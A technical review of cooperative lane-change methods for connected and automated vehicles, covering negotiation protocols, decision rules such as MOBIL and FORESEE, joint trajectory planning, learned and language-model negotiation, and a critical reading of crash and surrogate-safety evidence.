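Correa and colleagues based their 2021 simulation on this method. The host vehicle must broadcast its intended lane change more than 2 seconds in advance, which leaves 1 second for the messages and more than 1 second for the other car to make room. The host cancels the attempt if it hasn't changed lanes within 1 second after the planned time.

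The implicit method needs fewer types of message, and the host doesn't have to identify in advance which vehicles might help. Its weakness is that a change of path can have several causes. A follower that announces a slower path may be making room for the host, making room for another vehicle or preparing to leave the motorway. If two hosts have requested space, both may treat the same gap as theirs. The follower's message also doesn't specify how long it will keep the gap open.

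ETSI's study starts from the implicit method and adds explicit answers as an extension. The paths have identification numbers, so a car can accept one request and refuse another. In one example, an obstacle blocks the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, and a car in that lane and a car in the left lane both want to move into the middle lane at the same time. A car already in the middle lane accepts the request from the car facing the obstacle, which has much more to lose by waiting, and explicitly refuses the other.

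The 2024 reference design combines the two methods. Acceptance takes an explicit response, while an ordinary intent message serves as a refusal.

Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation in Cooperative Maneuvering using Conflict Analysis*, worked out when it is worth asking another vehicle for an explicit answer. They considered a car waiting to turn right onto a main road while another car approaches. Both cars broadcast limits on their future speed and acceleration. The waiting car uses these limits to calculate how soon it could clear the junction and the earliest and latest times the other car could arrive.

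If the waiting car can clear the junction before the approaching car's earliest possible arrival, it can go without asking. If it cannot clear the junction even by the latest possible arrival, it has to give way. A request is useful only between these two cases. Suppose the approaching car could arrive in 4 to 7 seconds, and the waiting car needs 5 to 8 seconds to clear the junction. Without an agreement, the waiting car has to stay put because the other car might arrive after 4 seconds. If it asks, the approaching car can agree to take at least 7 seconds to arrive, provided the waiting car is clear by then.

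The waiting car could already calculate from the broadcast limits that the other car might arrive as late as the seventh second. By answering, the other car also commits not to arrive earlier. The researchers tested the method at an intersection on the University of Michigan's test track, using two human-driven cars and commercially available radios. Negotiation saved time compared with sharing status and intentions alone, but the advantage shrank as messages took longer to arrive. The same reasoning applies to merges, but more vehicles can disrupt the calculation in a motorway lane change.

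### A negotiated cut-in on a proving ground

Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu tested a negotiated lane change in which the remote vehicle was a prototype car driving itself. It used an SAE level 3 highway pilot, which means the driver doesn't have to watch the road but must take over when the system alerts them.

A neighboring car sent a maneuver message signaling an intended merge. The highway pilot slowed down to open a gap, and the two cars exchanged further maneuver messages to settle their timing and paths while continuing to send status messages. The neighbor then merged in front of the prototype.

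The cars negotiated these cut-ins successfully in real time, which is good evidence that an existing automated driving function can act on a radio request. It is weaker evidence for the better safety and smoother traffic that Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu attribute to the system. A successful merge doesn't show whether the neighbor would have found a gap anyway. Two vehicles negotiating on a proving ground also don't face the busy partners and unpredictable traffic that made most attempts fail in the simulations of dense traffic.

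### When an agreement fails halfway

If an agreement fails before the host has left its lane, the host should be able to continue on its planned path, which it has kept free of conflicts. It can do this only if it has kept enough room in front. Suppose the host is travelling at 30 m/s behind a truck at 25 m/s. To match the truck's speed by braking at 2 m/s², it needs about 6 m on top of its normal following distance. A host that speeds up early to meet the gap can use up this reserve and then depend on the other vehicle to keep the agreement.

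A failure during the sideways movement is harder to handle. Regulation 157, the United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, defines an aborted lane change as one that ends with the vehicle back in its original lane. Going back is safe only if that lane is still free, and the car that was following the host may have started to move into the space it left. The host must therefore watch both lanes until it has finished crossing. Sometimes completing the lane change will be safer than returning.

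The regulation also requires the automated system not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It is easy to foresee that a remote vehicle might break off an agreement, since it may have to brake or swerve for unrelated reasons. Balaghiasefi, Düring and colleagues note in *Automatic Fault Detection and Execution Monitoring in Cooperative Maneuvering* that joint plans guarantee safety only if every participant follows them accurately. Their algorithm tracks each vehicle's progress through the plan and reacts when one deviates.

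In ETSI's study, the host starts its lane change only after its own sensors confirm the gap, because the remote vehicle's promise covers only that vehicle's movements. A motorcycle without a radio can ride into the gap without either car receiving a message. If a vehicle outside the agreement disrupts the maneuver in this way, the ordinary traffic rules apply again, and the host loses any claim to the gap.

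Positioning errors are another reason to check the gap directly. A 3 m error in the remote vehicle's reported position is a third of the 9 m that its braking opened. The message may also be deliberately false, which a later section covers.

The sensor check makes negotiation less useful to a host whose view is blocked. If a truck hides the follower, the host can still ask the follower to slow down and receive its agreement. But the host must then wait until its sensors detect the gap, and the agreement may have expired by then.

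## How shared data changes the decision to change lanes and the path taken

Shared data can improve both the decision to change lanes, which comes before any negotiation, and control of the car during the maneuver. Information about traffic several hundred meters ahead helps with the decision, while control requires precise data on the two or three nearest vehicles.

### MOBIL, the standard decision rule

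Researchers usually compare new decision rules with MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) divides a lane change into three stages: choosing a lane that suits the route, speeding up or slowing down to prepare, and deciding whether to move over now. MOBIL covers only the last stage. It uses the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles in the current and target lanes, which a car's own sensors can often supply.

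The rule compares predicted accelerations for the host, the follower in the target lane and the follower in the current lane. Let *h*, *n* and *o* be these accelerations if the host stays in its lane, and *h*′, *n*′ and *o*′ the accelerations if it changes lanes. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give two conditions for a lane change. The safety condition is

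*n*′ ≥ −*L*

which means that the new follower must not have to brake harder than a limit *L*, typically 4 m/s². The incentive condition is

(*h*′ − *h*) + *p* × (*n*′ − *n* + *o*′ − *o*) > Δ

The host changes lanes only if its gain in acceleration, plus the two followers' combined gain or loss multiplied by a weight *p*, exceeds a threshold Δ, often 0.2 m/s². The threshold prevents lane changes for trivial gains. The weight *p* is called the politeness factor and typically lies between 0 and 0.5. At *p* = 0, only the host's own gain counts, and at *p* = 1, the followers' gains and losses count as much as the host's.

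The accelerations come from a separate model of how drivers follow the vehicle in front. Treiber and Kesting use the Intelligent Driver Model. A vehicle traveling at speed *v*, at a distance *s* behind its leader and closing in at speed *w*, accelerates at

*a* × (1 − (*v*/*V*)⁴ − (*D*/*s*)²), where *D* = *d* + *vT* + *vw*/(2√(*ab*))

Here *V* is the driver's desired speed, *a* the maximum acceleration and *b* a comfortable deceleration. *D* is the gap the driver wants to keep. It consists of a minimum distance *d*, the distance covered in a time *T*, and an allowance for closing in on the leader.

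In the earlier example, the follower is 40 m behind the host at 38 m/s and the host is at 30 m/s. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated cars with *d* = 2 m, *T* = 0.8 s, *a* = 1.5 m/s² and *b* = 2 m/s². With these values, *D* is about 120 m. If 38 m/s is the follower's desired speed, the model predicts braking at 13.5 m/s², and the lane change fails the safety condition. The gap would have to be about 74 m to meet the condition.

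No ordinary car can brake at 13.5 m/s², and about 1.1 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision, as shown in the first section. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that the model overreacts when another vehicle cuts in and leaves a very small gap. MOBIL combined with this model is therefore quite conservative about lane changes in front of fast followers.

### FORESEE, a rule that looks 500 m ahead

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues designed FORESEE to sort vehicles into lanes by desired speed, with slower vehicles on the right and faster ones on the left. Each vehicle applies the rule itself, using the positions and speeds in other vehicles' status messages. The positions only need to be accurate enough to identify the lane, and vehicles don't have to share their intentions.

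The software first estimates the speed of the current lane and each neighboring lane. For each lane, it uses the speed of the slowest vehicle within 500 m ahead, because vehicles behind that one will probably have to slow to its speed.

It then checks whether to move right. If the two lane speeds differ by no more than 0.5 m/s, the car stays in its lane. If the right lane is faster, moving there is worthwhile. If the right lane is slower, the car moves only if its desired speed is more than 0.5 m/s below 1.3 times the right lane's speed.

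For a move to the left, the lane speeds must also differ by more than 0.5 m/s, and the car's desired speed must exceed 1.3 times its current lane's speed by more than 0.5 m/s. These margins keep cars from switching back and forth between lanes with similar speeds.

The last step is a comfort check, which requires that neither the host nor its new follower has to brake harder than 3 m/s² after the lane change. In the example of the fast follower, this raises the smallest acceptable gap from 74 m to about 85 m.

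Because of the factor of 1.3, some cars accept a lane slower than they would like. For example, a car with a desired speed of 97 km/h stays in the right lane behind a truck traveling at 79 km/h. Without this factor, too few vehicles would move right, and the left lanes could become congested.

Taking the slowest vehicle's speed as the lane's speed also gives a single report a lot of influence. One stationary vehicle reduces its lane's speed to zero for every car within 500 m behind it. A car traveling at 120 km/h then has a reason to leave that lane about 15 seconds before reaching the obstacle. A false report of a stationary vehicle would have the same effect.

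### The same traffic under both rules

Suppose a host vehicle in the left lane is traveling at 28 m/s, but its desired speed is 33.3 m/s (120 km/h). One car is 35 m ahead of it and another is 35 m behind, both also traveling at 28 m/s. The car behind has the same desired speed as the host. In the middle lane, the next vehicle is a car 150 m ahead of the host, also traveling at 28 m/s, and no vehicle is close behind. A truck in the middle lane is 400 m ahead of the host, traveling at 22 m/s.

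Under MOBIL, the host would accelerate at 0.02 m/s² if it stayed and 0.71 m/s² if it moved to the middle lane, a gain of 0.69. The car behind it would gain 0.57, because its new leader would be 75 m away. At *p* = 1, the total gain is 1.26 m/s², well above the threshold of 0.2, so the host changes lanes. The calculation does not include the truck.

Under FORESEE, the speed of the middle lane is 22 m/s because of the truck. The host would move there only if its desired speed were below 1.3 × 22 − 0.5 = 28.1 m/s. Its desired speed is 33.3 m/s, so it stays in the left lane. If it had moved over, it would have caught up with the truck in about a minute at its current speed.

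The radio matters here because the truck is probably beyond the range of the host's sensors. If the truck were instead the next vehicle in the middle lane, 150 m ahead, a long-range radar could detect it, and both rules would have the same information about it. MOBIL would still favor the lane change, with a gain of 0.37 m/s² for the host alone, and FORESEE would still reject it. Some of the difference between the rules therefore comes from how they use information, not from the radio.

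### How much FORESEE improved traffic flow

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues compared the rules on the same kind of simulated 5 km motorway as in their negotiation studies, again with 80% cars. Trucks could not use the left lane. Densities ranged from 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometer per lane, and the simulation included lost radio messages. They set MOBIL's politeness factor to 1 because they assumed considerate lane changes would help traffic flow.

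With MOBIL, slow and fast vehicles mixed freely in the right and middle lanes. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.03 m/s² produced more lane changes, but after many of the extra ones the vehicle soon returned to its old lane. Vehicles came no closer to their desired speeds.

FORESEE produced fewer lane changes and higher speeds. At 20 vehicles per kilometer per lane, the average speed was 91.7 km/h, about 5% higher than the 87.2 km/h under MOBIL. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues calculate that this lets the road carry 532 more vehicles per hour. That figure appears to cover both directions together, because traffic flow is density times speed, and an extra 4.5 km/h at this density adds about 90 vehicles per hour in each lane, or 540 across six lanes.

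Average speeds were about the same under both rules in very light and very dense traffic. In light traffic, vehicles can change lanes freely under either rule, and in dense traffic there are too few gaps for the choice of rule to matter much. Trucks were slightly slower with FORESEE because most stayed in the right lane. Average energy use was similar despite the higher overall speed.

The gains were larger when a stationary obstacle blocked the right lane. Under FORESEE, only a sixth to a quarter as many vehicles got stuck there as under MOBIL. At densities up to 30 vehicles per kilometer per lane, the system could raise average speeds by 8% to 10%, which the researchers equate to 942 more vehicles per hour. The slowest cars benefited most, with the first-percentile speed rising by 53% to 93%.

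The comparison is good evidence that FORESEE works better than MOBIL in the simulated traffic. It doesn't show how much of the gain requires V2X, because the researchers changed the decision rule and the available information at the same time. Running FORESEE with only onboard sensor data would help separate the two effects. The researchers also chose FORESEE's settings to perform best across the scenarios they tested, so the gain might be smaller on a different road.

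The main results come from simulations in which every vehicle has V2X. In further simulations, half the vehicles used FORESEE and half used MOBIL without radios. Vehicles still sorted themselves by desired speed, though less strongly. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues report that the benefits continued, but the sorting is the only result they give for this mixed traffic, so the size of the speed gain is unclear.

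All of these results concern efficiency. The Intelligent Driver Model is designed to be free of collisions, and *Agents for Traffic Simulation* explains that MOBIL's safety condition extends this property to lane changes. A simulation built on these models therefore can't test whether better information prevents crashes.

FORESEE also identifies lane changes that might justify a negotiation. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues call a lane change "wanted but not possible" when it meets the incentive condition but fails the comfort check. The share of time vehicles spent in this state rose with density, then fell at 35 and 40 vehicles per kilometer per lane, where all traffic was slow and fewer vehicles had an incentive to change lanes. With an obstacle ahead, a host vehicle in this state could request room well before reaching the queue.

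### Planning two paths together

Once the host has decided to change lanes, its software has to calculate how to accelerate and steer. If the follower is also connected, one calculation can cover the movements of both cars.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and need another 20 m between them within 5 seconds. A common measure of effort is the square of the acceleration, added up over time. If only the follower acts, the least-effort plan is to brake at 2.4 m/s² and ease off steadily to zero, which leaves the follower 6 m/s slower. If the host speeds up while the follower slows down, each provides 10 m. Both then start at 1.2 m/s², and each car's speed changes by 3 m/s. Halving a car's acceleration cuts its effort to a quarter, so the two cars together use half the effort that the follower would use alone. This works only if the host has room to speed up in its own lane.

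Li, Chavez Armijos and Cassandras (2024), in *Robust Optimal Lane-changing Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, turn this idea into a full optimization for two connected cars and a human driver. The host is in the slow lane. In the fast lane, a connected car is in front and the human driver is behind it. The host's basic cost is

*αt* + ½*β*∫*u*² d*t* + *γ*(*v* − *V*)²

where *t* is the duration of the maneuver, *u* the acceleration, *v* the final speed and *V* the desired speed. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* determine how much time, effort and a wrong final speed matter. The plan also has to respect the limits on each car's speed, acceleration and steering.

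The spacing constraints require a car to stay behind its leader by at least the distance it covers in 1.8 seconds, plus an allowance for vehicle length. At 30 m/s, that is more than 54 m, about twice the 26 m target gap for FORESEE's simulated cars. During the sideways movement, each car has an elliptical safety zone that lengthens with its speed, and the other car's center must stay outside it.

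The host can enter the fast lane between the connected car and the human driver, or in front of the connected car. If it goes between them, the software has to predict how the human will react. It plans the connected cars' paths, predicts the human's response, and repeats the two steps until the plans stop changing. If the host goes in front, the human only has to keep following the connected car, so the plan needs no model of the human's behavior. Li and colleagues show that it is better to go in front when the two connected cars start close together and between when they start far apart.

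For such a plan to work, each connected car needs the other's position, speed and heading at a known time, as well as its desired speed and acceleration limits. If each car solves the problem itself, both must use the same cost weights, or they may calculate different plans. Using the same weights could be difficult because manufacturers would set their own costs under the European message proposal. The connected cars also need an estimate of the human-driven car's position and speed with a known maximum error. The safety guarantee in the study by Li and colleagues relies on such a limit.

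*Accelerating Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) addresses a larger version of the problem, in which one scheme coordinates all the connected vehicles inside a control zone. Its constraints prevent rear-end collisions within a lane and conflicts between vehicles in different lanes. The number of pairs that the planner has to keep apart grows with the number of vehicles, and the study uses neural networks to speed up the calculation.

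Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, take a simpler approach, optimizing only the host car's steering once other software has approved the lane change. At each step, their controller finds the steering commands that best bring the car to the center of the new lane without abrupt movements, applies the first command, and then recalculates. A lane change takes about 2.4 seconds, with a peak sideways acceleration of about 2.8 m/s². Mu and colleagues describe this as comfortable, although it is more than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

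The steering calculation contains no spacing constraints. Separate software checks the gap before the lane change and controls the following distance. The gap check has to allow for what may happen during the crossing, because a following vehicle that is 8 m/s faster closes 19 m in 2.4 seconds.

### Advice from the roadside

A roadside unit can also send cars advice on which lane to use. In *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving*, Correa, Alms and colleagues designed messages for this as part of the EU-funded TransAID project. A roadside unit can combine vehicles' messages with data from cameras and sensors in the road surface. Its antenna is higher than a car's, which usually gives it a longer range, and it can advise several vehicles at once instead of leaving them to negotiate in pairs.

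Each piece of advice goes to one specific vehicle. Lane advice gives the target lane and the position, time and speed for the change. It can also specify a point where the car should ask its driver to take over if it has not changed lanes. Other advice covers the speed to drive, the gap to leave, or when to hand control to the driver. The car reports whether it has accepted the advice, and still has to coordinate its movements with the vehicles around it.

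Correa and colleagues tested roadside advice on a simulated two-lane motorway with a section where automated driving was not allowed. In the baseline, cars handed control to their drivers close to the start of that section. With the advice, the handovers took place at different times and positions, and vehicles had far fewer encounters with a time to collision below 3 seconds. This improvement came from spreading out the handovers, so it does not show that lane advice makes lane changes safer.

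Lane advice could provide much the same foresight as FORESEE, and a common planner could avoid sending too many cars to the same lane. But lane advice works only where there is roadside equipment. FORESEE needs no roadside units, but it needs enough connected vehicles ahead to report the speed of each lane.

### Learning when to change lanes

People wrote the MOBIL and FORESEE rules, but in reinforcement learning, software develops a decision rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Mu and colleagues trained connected cars together this way, with one reward for the whole group. The main goal was to form platoons, in which connected cars follow each other closely. In the simulation, a connected car stayed 1 second behind another connected car but 1.5 seconds behind a human driver.

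Each car decides once a second whether to move left, move right or stay in its lane. It uses its own sensors for traffic from 40 m behind to 80 m ahead. For the road from 80 to 300 m ahead, it receives a summary of the connected vehicles in each lane, including their average speed and the distance to the nearest one.

During training, a neural network in each car scores the three choices, and another network combines the scores into a value for the group. A higher score for one car never lowers the group's value, so after training each car can pick its own highest-scoring choice without the second network. The reward favors speed and lasting platoons and penalizes collisions, short times to collision and unnecessary lane changes.

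The researchers compared the result with MOBIL and with a rule called Greedy. Under Greedy, a car changes lanes only if the move meets MOBIL's criteria and brings the car closer to another connected vehicle. They ran 100 tests of each method at each penetration rate.

| Penetration rate | Connected cars in platoons | Mean speed of all vehicles (m/s) | Estimated capacity (vehicles per hour per lane) |
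|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10%, 28%, 35% | 18.5, 18.5, 18.5 | 1,440; 1,454; 1,457 |
| 37.5% | 52%, 69%, 81% | 19.1, 19.0, 19.1 | 1,654; 1,726; 1,739 |
| 50% | 70%, 79%, 89% | 19.5, 19.3, 19.4 | 1,809; 1,884; 1,909 |

*Each cell gives MOBIL first, then Greedy, then the learned method.*

The learned method formed the most platoons at every penetration rate but did not raise the average speed. At 50% penetration, its estimated capacity was only 1.3% higher than Greedy's. Capacity rose from the top row to the bottom mostly because more connected cars could follow each other closely, which helped all three methods.

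Mu and colleagues highlight a 25% improvement over Greedy at the lowest penetration rate, 12.5%, which is only three connected cars in their 24-vehicle simulation. This improvement, from 28% to 35%, means that about 0.2 more cars were in a platoon on average.

The learned method had no collisions in these tests, while MOBIL had a collision rate of up to 2%. Hand-written safety checks account for at least part of this difference. One check blocked any lane change with a time to collision of 2.5 seconds or less to vehicles in the target lane. Another stopped two connected cars from choosing the same gap at the same moment. The learned method and Greedy both had these checks, but MOBIL relied on its own safety condition. The second check is centralized and works instantly in the simulation. On a real road, cars would need to exchange messages to decide which one gets the gap.

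Performance could collapse late in training without a step that kept the network's internal values in a stable range. The learned rule also depended heavily on the choice of rewards. When the researchers removed both rewards for platoons, the share of connected cars in platoons at 50% penetration fell to 73%, and each car made about five lane changes in an 80-second run. However, making the simulated human drivers up to 10% calmer or more aggressive changed the main results by less than 5%.

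*World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* (2026) combines a learned method with explicit plans to control connected cars at a motorway entrance where the joining lane ends. The cars normally follow the learned method, but a cooperative plan can temporarily override the speed of selected cars. The plan specifies each car's lane, target speed and strongest permitted braking, as well as when to start and how long to hold the speed. It doesn't control lane changes directly. An engineer can read and check the plan before the cars act on it, which is harder with a neural network's output.

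### Negotiating in language

Some researchers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for negotiation between vehicles. *CoLMDriver* (2025) introduced a system that covers everything from sensor data through negotiation to control of the car. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) build on part of its design in *CoLMIN* and try to prevent negotiations from getting stuck.

One example is a car turning left at an intersection while another goes straight on. If each car proposes only one plan, both plans may depend on the other car giving way, and the cars may keep repeating them. In CoLMIN, the language model generates several plans in each round, each covering the actions of all the cars involved, and an evaluator scores them. The system feeds suggestions from one round into the next and checks the history for repeated or overconfident proposals.

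Huang and colleagues tested CoLMIN in ten difficult scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. In the lane-change scenario, it improved safety by 8% and the success rate by 13% compared with existing methods. These results suggest that considering several plans helps when vehicles' routes conflict, but they don't show that a language model does this better than a simpler program.

A negotiation ends when a plan reaches the required score or when the system runs out of rounds, so it can end without an acceptable plan.

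Time is another problem, because several rounds of discussion could easily take too long on a computer suitable for a car. *MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a computer needs about 270 milliseconds to generate an intention and a short plan of around 20 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, 75 tokens take about a second, which is all the time the 2024 reference design allows for negotiation. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues allowed only half a second in their simulations with several possible partners.

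Mondal and colleagues therefore allow no repeated rounds. Each car sends its intention and plan to a roadside server, where a model that handles both images and text approves the plan, rejects it, or makes a single attempt to revise it. If the answer comes too late, the car drives cautiously, for example by staying in its lane and slowing down.

A conventional program checks every plan that the model approves or revises and rejects any that would put two vehicles too close together in the same lane. In the CARLA simulator, the system completed maneuvers faster than a reinforcement learning method, a first-come, first-served rule, and cars acting alone. It also reduced unnecessary braking and unsafe closeness between vehicles.

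The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) notes that language makes vehicles' intentions easier to inspect, but that practical systems still need synchronized timing, a reliable link between the words and the car's controls, and safety checks. The check in MIND-CAVs meets only part of these needs because it compares a car's plan only with other plans on the server, which has no plans from vehicles without radios.

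## Whether cooperative lane changes prevent collisions

Checking that a plan is safe reduces the chance that cooperation will cause a crash. The number of crashes cooperation could prevent depends first on how many involve a lane change.

### How many crashes involve a lane change

Lane changes lead to many minor crashes and few deaths. Wang (2019), in *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, counted the US crashes that blind-spot and lane-change systems could in principle prevent. Between 2011 and 2015, about 503,000 such crashes a year injured about 188,000 people and killed 542. Crashes in which a vehicle drifted out of its lane killed about 27 times as many people.

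Wang's count was for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. More recent figures in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* show the same pattern.

| What the figures count | All severities | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that blind-spot and lane-change systems could address, 2011–2015 | 8.7% of crashes | 1.6% of deaths |
| Vehicles merging or changing lanes just before a crash, 2023 | 5.7% of vehicles | 1.7% of vehicles |
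| Sideswipes between moving vehicles, 2023 | 14.8% of crashes | 2.6% of crashes |

*The middle row covers crashes involving one or two vehicles.*

Sideswipes are a poor match for lane-change crashes because they include cars that drift sideways or scrape an oncoming vehicle, and leave out lane changes that end with the follower hitting the host from behind. The other two rows match lane changes more closely, and in both the share of deaths is under 2%. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* reports 39,254 road deaths that year. If Wang's share still held, about 630 of those people died in lane-change crashes.

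That is roughly the most that perfect lane changes by cars could save in the United States. The true limit is somewhat higher, because Wang left out crashes that a heavy truck or bus set off and crashes not reported to the police.

Not all of that benefit is due to V2X. Humans were driving in nearly all of these crashes, and a driver who forgets to look over a shoulder can cause a crash that a car with working rear sensors would avoid without a radio. For an automated vehicle, V2X adds a benefit only when it prevents a crash that the vehicle's own sensors would not have prevented.

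### What surrogate safety measures can hide

Few studies of cooperative lane changes can be based on crash counts, because crashes are so rare. Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles in 2023, and about 556,000 vehicles crashed while merging or changing lanes, or one for every 5.8 million miles driven. At that rate, a simulation of 750 cars travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway would have to cover about 140 hours of traffic for one car to crash while merging or changing lanes.

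Researchers use surrogate safety measures, which they study in place of crashes. The most common is time to collision, and many studies treat anything below 3 seconds as hazardous. Others are headway, the time between two vehicles passing the same point, and how hard the following vehicle brakes in response to a lane change.

The same time to collision can involve very different levels of danger. To just avoid a collision, the following car has to brake at a rate equal to its closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. A car 3 m behind another and 2 m/s faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds and needs to brake at only 0.7 m/s². A car 30 m behind and 20 m/s faster has the same time to collision but needs to brake at 6.7 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. In slow queues, a very short time to collision may therefore mean little more than a risk of minor bumper damage.

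A better average may also not mean fewer crashes, because crashes come from the few worst encounters. If V2X turned many 2-second encounters into 3-second ones but left the half-second ones unchanged, the average would improve, but the number of crashes might not change.

A study's findings can also depend on whether it counts hazardous encounters per lane change or per kilometer. A car that changes lanes ten times as often can have more hazardous encounters per kilometer even if each lane change is safer.

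A result of "no crashes" may also come from the driving model, since many of these studies use the collision-free Intelligent Driver Model.

### Evidence from simulated work zones

The most favorable safety results come from simulated roadworks, where a closed lane forces vehicles to merge. In *Assessing the Impact of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication on Lane Change Safety*, Nour, Zaki and Abdel-Aty linked a traffic simulator to a radio network simulator, so that messages could get lost as they do on a real road. They varied the share of vehicles able to communicate, the radio range and whether vehicles merged early or late, and measured safety by time to collision.

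Safety generally improved with more connected vehicles and longer radio range. Poor communication significantly reduced the benefit, most of all when vehicles merged late. A vehicle near the end of its lane has little time to wait for another message if one goes missing, and fewer gaps to choose from.

In a companion simulation, a roadside unit announced the work zone and connected vehicles then coordinated their lane changes by radio. The simulation tested three settings for how reliable the radio link had to be before the roadside unit would transmit. At the strictest setting, the mean time to collision was 0.247 seconds longer with 100% of vehicles connected than with 10%, the largest improvement in the study. At the two looser settings, traffic did better with 70% of vehicles connected than with 100%.

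Heavier use of the radio channel may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. When every vehicle was connected, the channel was busy about half the time at all three settings, yet at the strictest setting, connecting every vehicle still gave the best result.

Suppose a follower is 8 m/s faster than the car that moves in front of it, starts to brake after 0.4 seconds and can brake at 8 m/s². It can avoid a collision only if the time to collision is at least 0.9 seconds when the car moves in. An extra 0.247 seconds therefore prevents a crash only if the time to collision would otherwise have been between about 0.65 and 0.9 seconds. If it would already have been 1.5 seconds, the extra time reduces the braking required from 3.6 to 3.0 m/s², which is more comfortable but makes little difference to safety.

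The improvement could still be valuable if it came mainly from encounters with the shortest times to collision, and there is some sign that it did. With 10% of vehicles connected, the most common times were around half a second. When more vehicles were connected, more of the times fell between 2 and 3 seconds. However, these distributions seem to cover only encounters below 3 seconds, and the average within that group can rise even if the number of hazardous encounters also rises.

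The differences were statistically significant, with less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of arising by chance. With thousands of measurements, even a tiny difference can pass that test, so significance doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter. Many of the measurements are also not independent, because they come from a simulation in which the same vehicles interact repeatedly.

More than 90% of attempted merges succeeded in most scenarios. However, some of those rates are based on few attempts, as few as seven at 30% penetration. Seven successes out of seven would be compatible with a true success rate of only about 65%.

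Both work-zone simulations compare traffic with more and fewer connected vehicles, so neither measures what a radio adds to an automated vehicle that already has good sensors.

### Connected and sensor-only vehicles at a closed lane

For the *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving (CHAD) Safety Study* in Queensland, Australia, Hussain, Larue and colleagues (2023) built a prototype automated car that could receive messages from roadside equipment. They tested it on a track and measured how the radio link performed. They then used the measurements in a large number of randomized simulations, running the automated vehicle through each scenario with and without the messages.

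In one scenario, roadworks closed a lane. The sensor-only vehicle had to detect the closure itself and then find a gap in the next lane. The connected vehicle received a message with the speed limit, the road layout and the path it could drive, well before its sensors could detect the roadworks. Hussain and colleagues had expected the messages to reduce crashes and near crashes.

The simulation recorded no crashes for either the connected vehicle or the sensor-only one, so it did not show a reduction in collisions. The sensor-only vehicle was conservative and rarely forced others to brake hard. The connected vehicle changed lanes earlier and got stuck in the closed lane far less often, but it also accepted shorter gaps, had shorter headways and caused harder braking.

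The connected vehicle did somewhat worse on the surrogate measures, but this doesn't mean that the messages made it less safe, because the two vehicles used different rules for changing lanes. The sensor-only vehicle weighed its own benefit against that of the vehicles around it, while the connected vehicle used a more aggressive strategy. Hussain and colleagues note that engineers could adjust the strategy to leave larger gaps, though the vehicle would then complete fewer lane changes.

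The difference in strategy also weakens the evidence that communication raises the success rate. Part of the increase must come from accepting smaller gaps, which a vehicle can do without communication. The comparison between FORESEE and MOBIL has the same flaw. A fairer test would give both vehicles the same lane-change rule and vary only the information they receive.

Communication quality had no measurable effect on safety in the roadworks scenario, which seems to contradict the finding by Nour and colleagues. The kind of message probably explains the difference. A closed lane stays closed for hours, so a car that misses one message about it can use the next, but information about a moving car is out of date within a second or two.

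*A Cooperative Lane-Change Behaviour Evaluation for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares connected and sensor-only vehicles at a simulated lane closure, with design speeds of 40, 60 and 80 km/h. At 40 km/h in heavy traffic, connected vehicles completed 91% to 96% of their lane changes, while sensor-only vehicles completed 10% to 11%. Neither kind had a collision while changing lanes.

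The study used versions of MOBIL and the Intelligent Driver Model modified to allow near misses and crashes, so the absence of collisions is more informative than it would be with the standard models. It is still only weak evidence about real crashes, which also result from sensor faults, software errors and drivers who behave in ways no model includes.

The setup closely resembles the roadworks scenario in CHAD, whose sensor-only vehicle also used a rule much like MOBIL with a politeness factor. The two results may therefore come from the same line of work. It is unclear whether the studies share a simulator or data, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

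A success rate of 10% is also very low for a lane closure, where human drivers usually merge eventually. This suggests that the sensor-only vehicle was unusually cautious in heavy traffic, and that a less cautious one would have reduced the difference in success rates.

### Why a cautious vehicle gains mobility more than safety

Both results follow from how cautious software makes decisions. It changes lanes only if the maneuver would be safe in the worst case it considers plausible, so information that rules out some bad cases mainly lets it accept more gaps in traffic.

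Suppose the host and a follower in the next lane are both travelling at 30 m/s. The lane change takes 3 seconds and must end with at least 30 m between them, which is a one-second headway at that speed. The host's sensors measure the follower's position and speed but can't detect whether it is about to accelerate, so the host's plan allows for the follower to accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout. The follower would then gain 9 m, so the host needs a starting gap of 39 m.

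If the follower broadcasts that it will hold its speed, a gap of 30 m is enough, so the connected host can accept gaps between 30 and 39 m. Most followers hold their speed, so the sensor-only host usually ends up with a gap of at least 39 m and a headway of at least 1.3 seconds. The connected host sometimes ends up with only 30 m and one second. Its surrogate measures therefore look worse, although both hosts applied the same safety rule.

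The extra 9 m was a safety margin in case the prediction was wrong. If the follower accelerates after all, the connected host that started with a 30 m gap ends up with 21 m, and the follower is 6 m/s faster. The time to collision is then 3.5 seconds. The connected host has given up part of its margin for mobility, but enough remains that mild braking of about 0.9 m/s² avoids a crash.

Engineers could instead keep the 39 m requirement and use the message only as an additional check. The car would then complete no more lane changes than before, but each one would be a little safer. Few researchers test this option because it would bring no gain in traffic flow and almost no measurable gain in safety.

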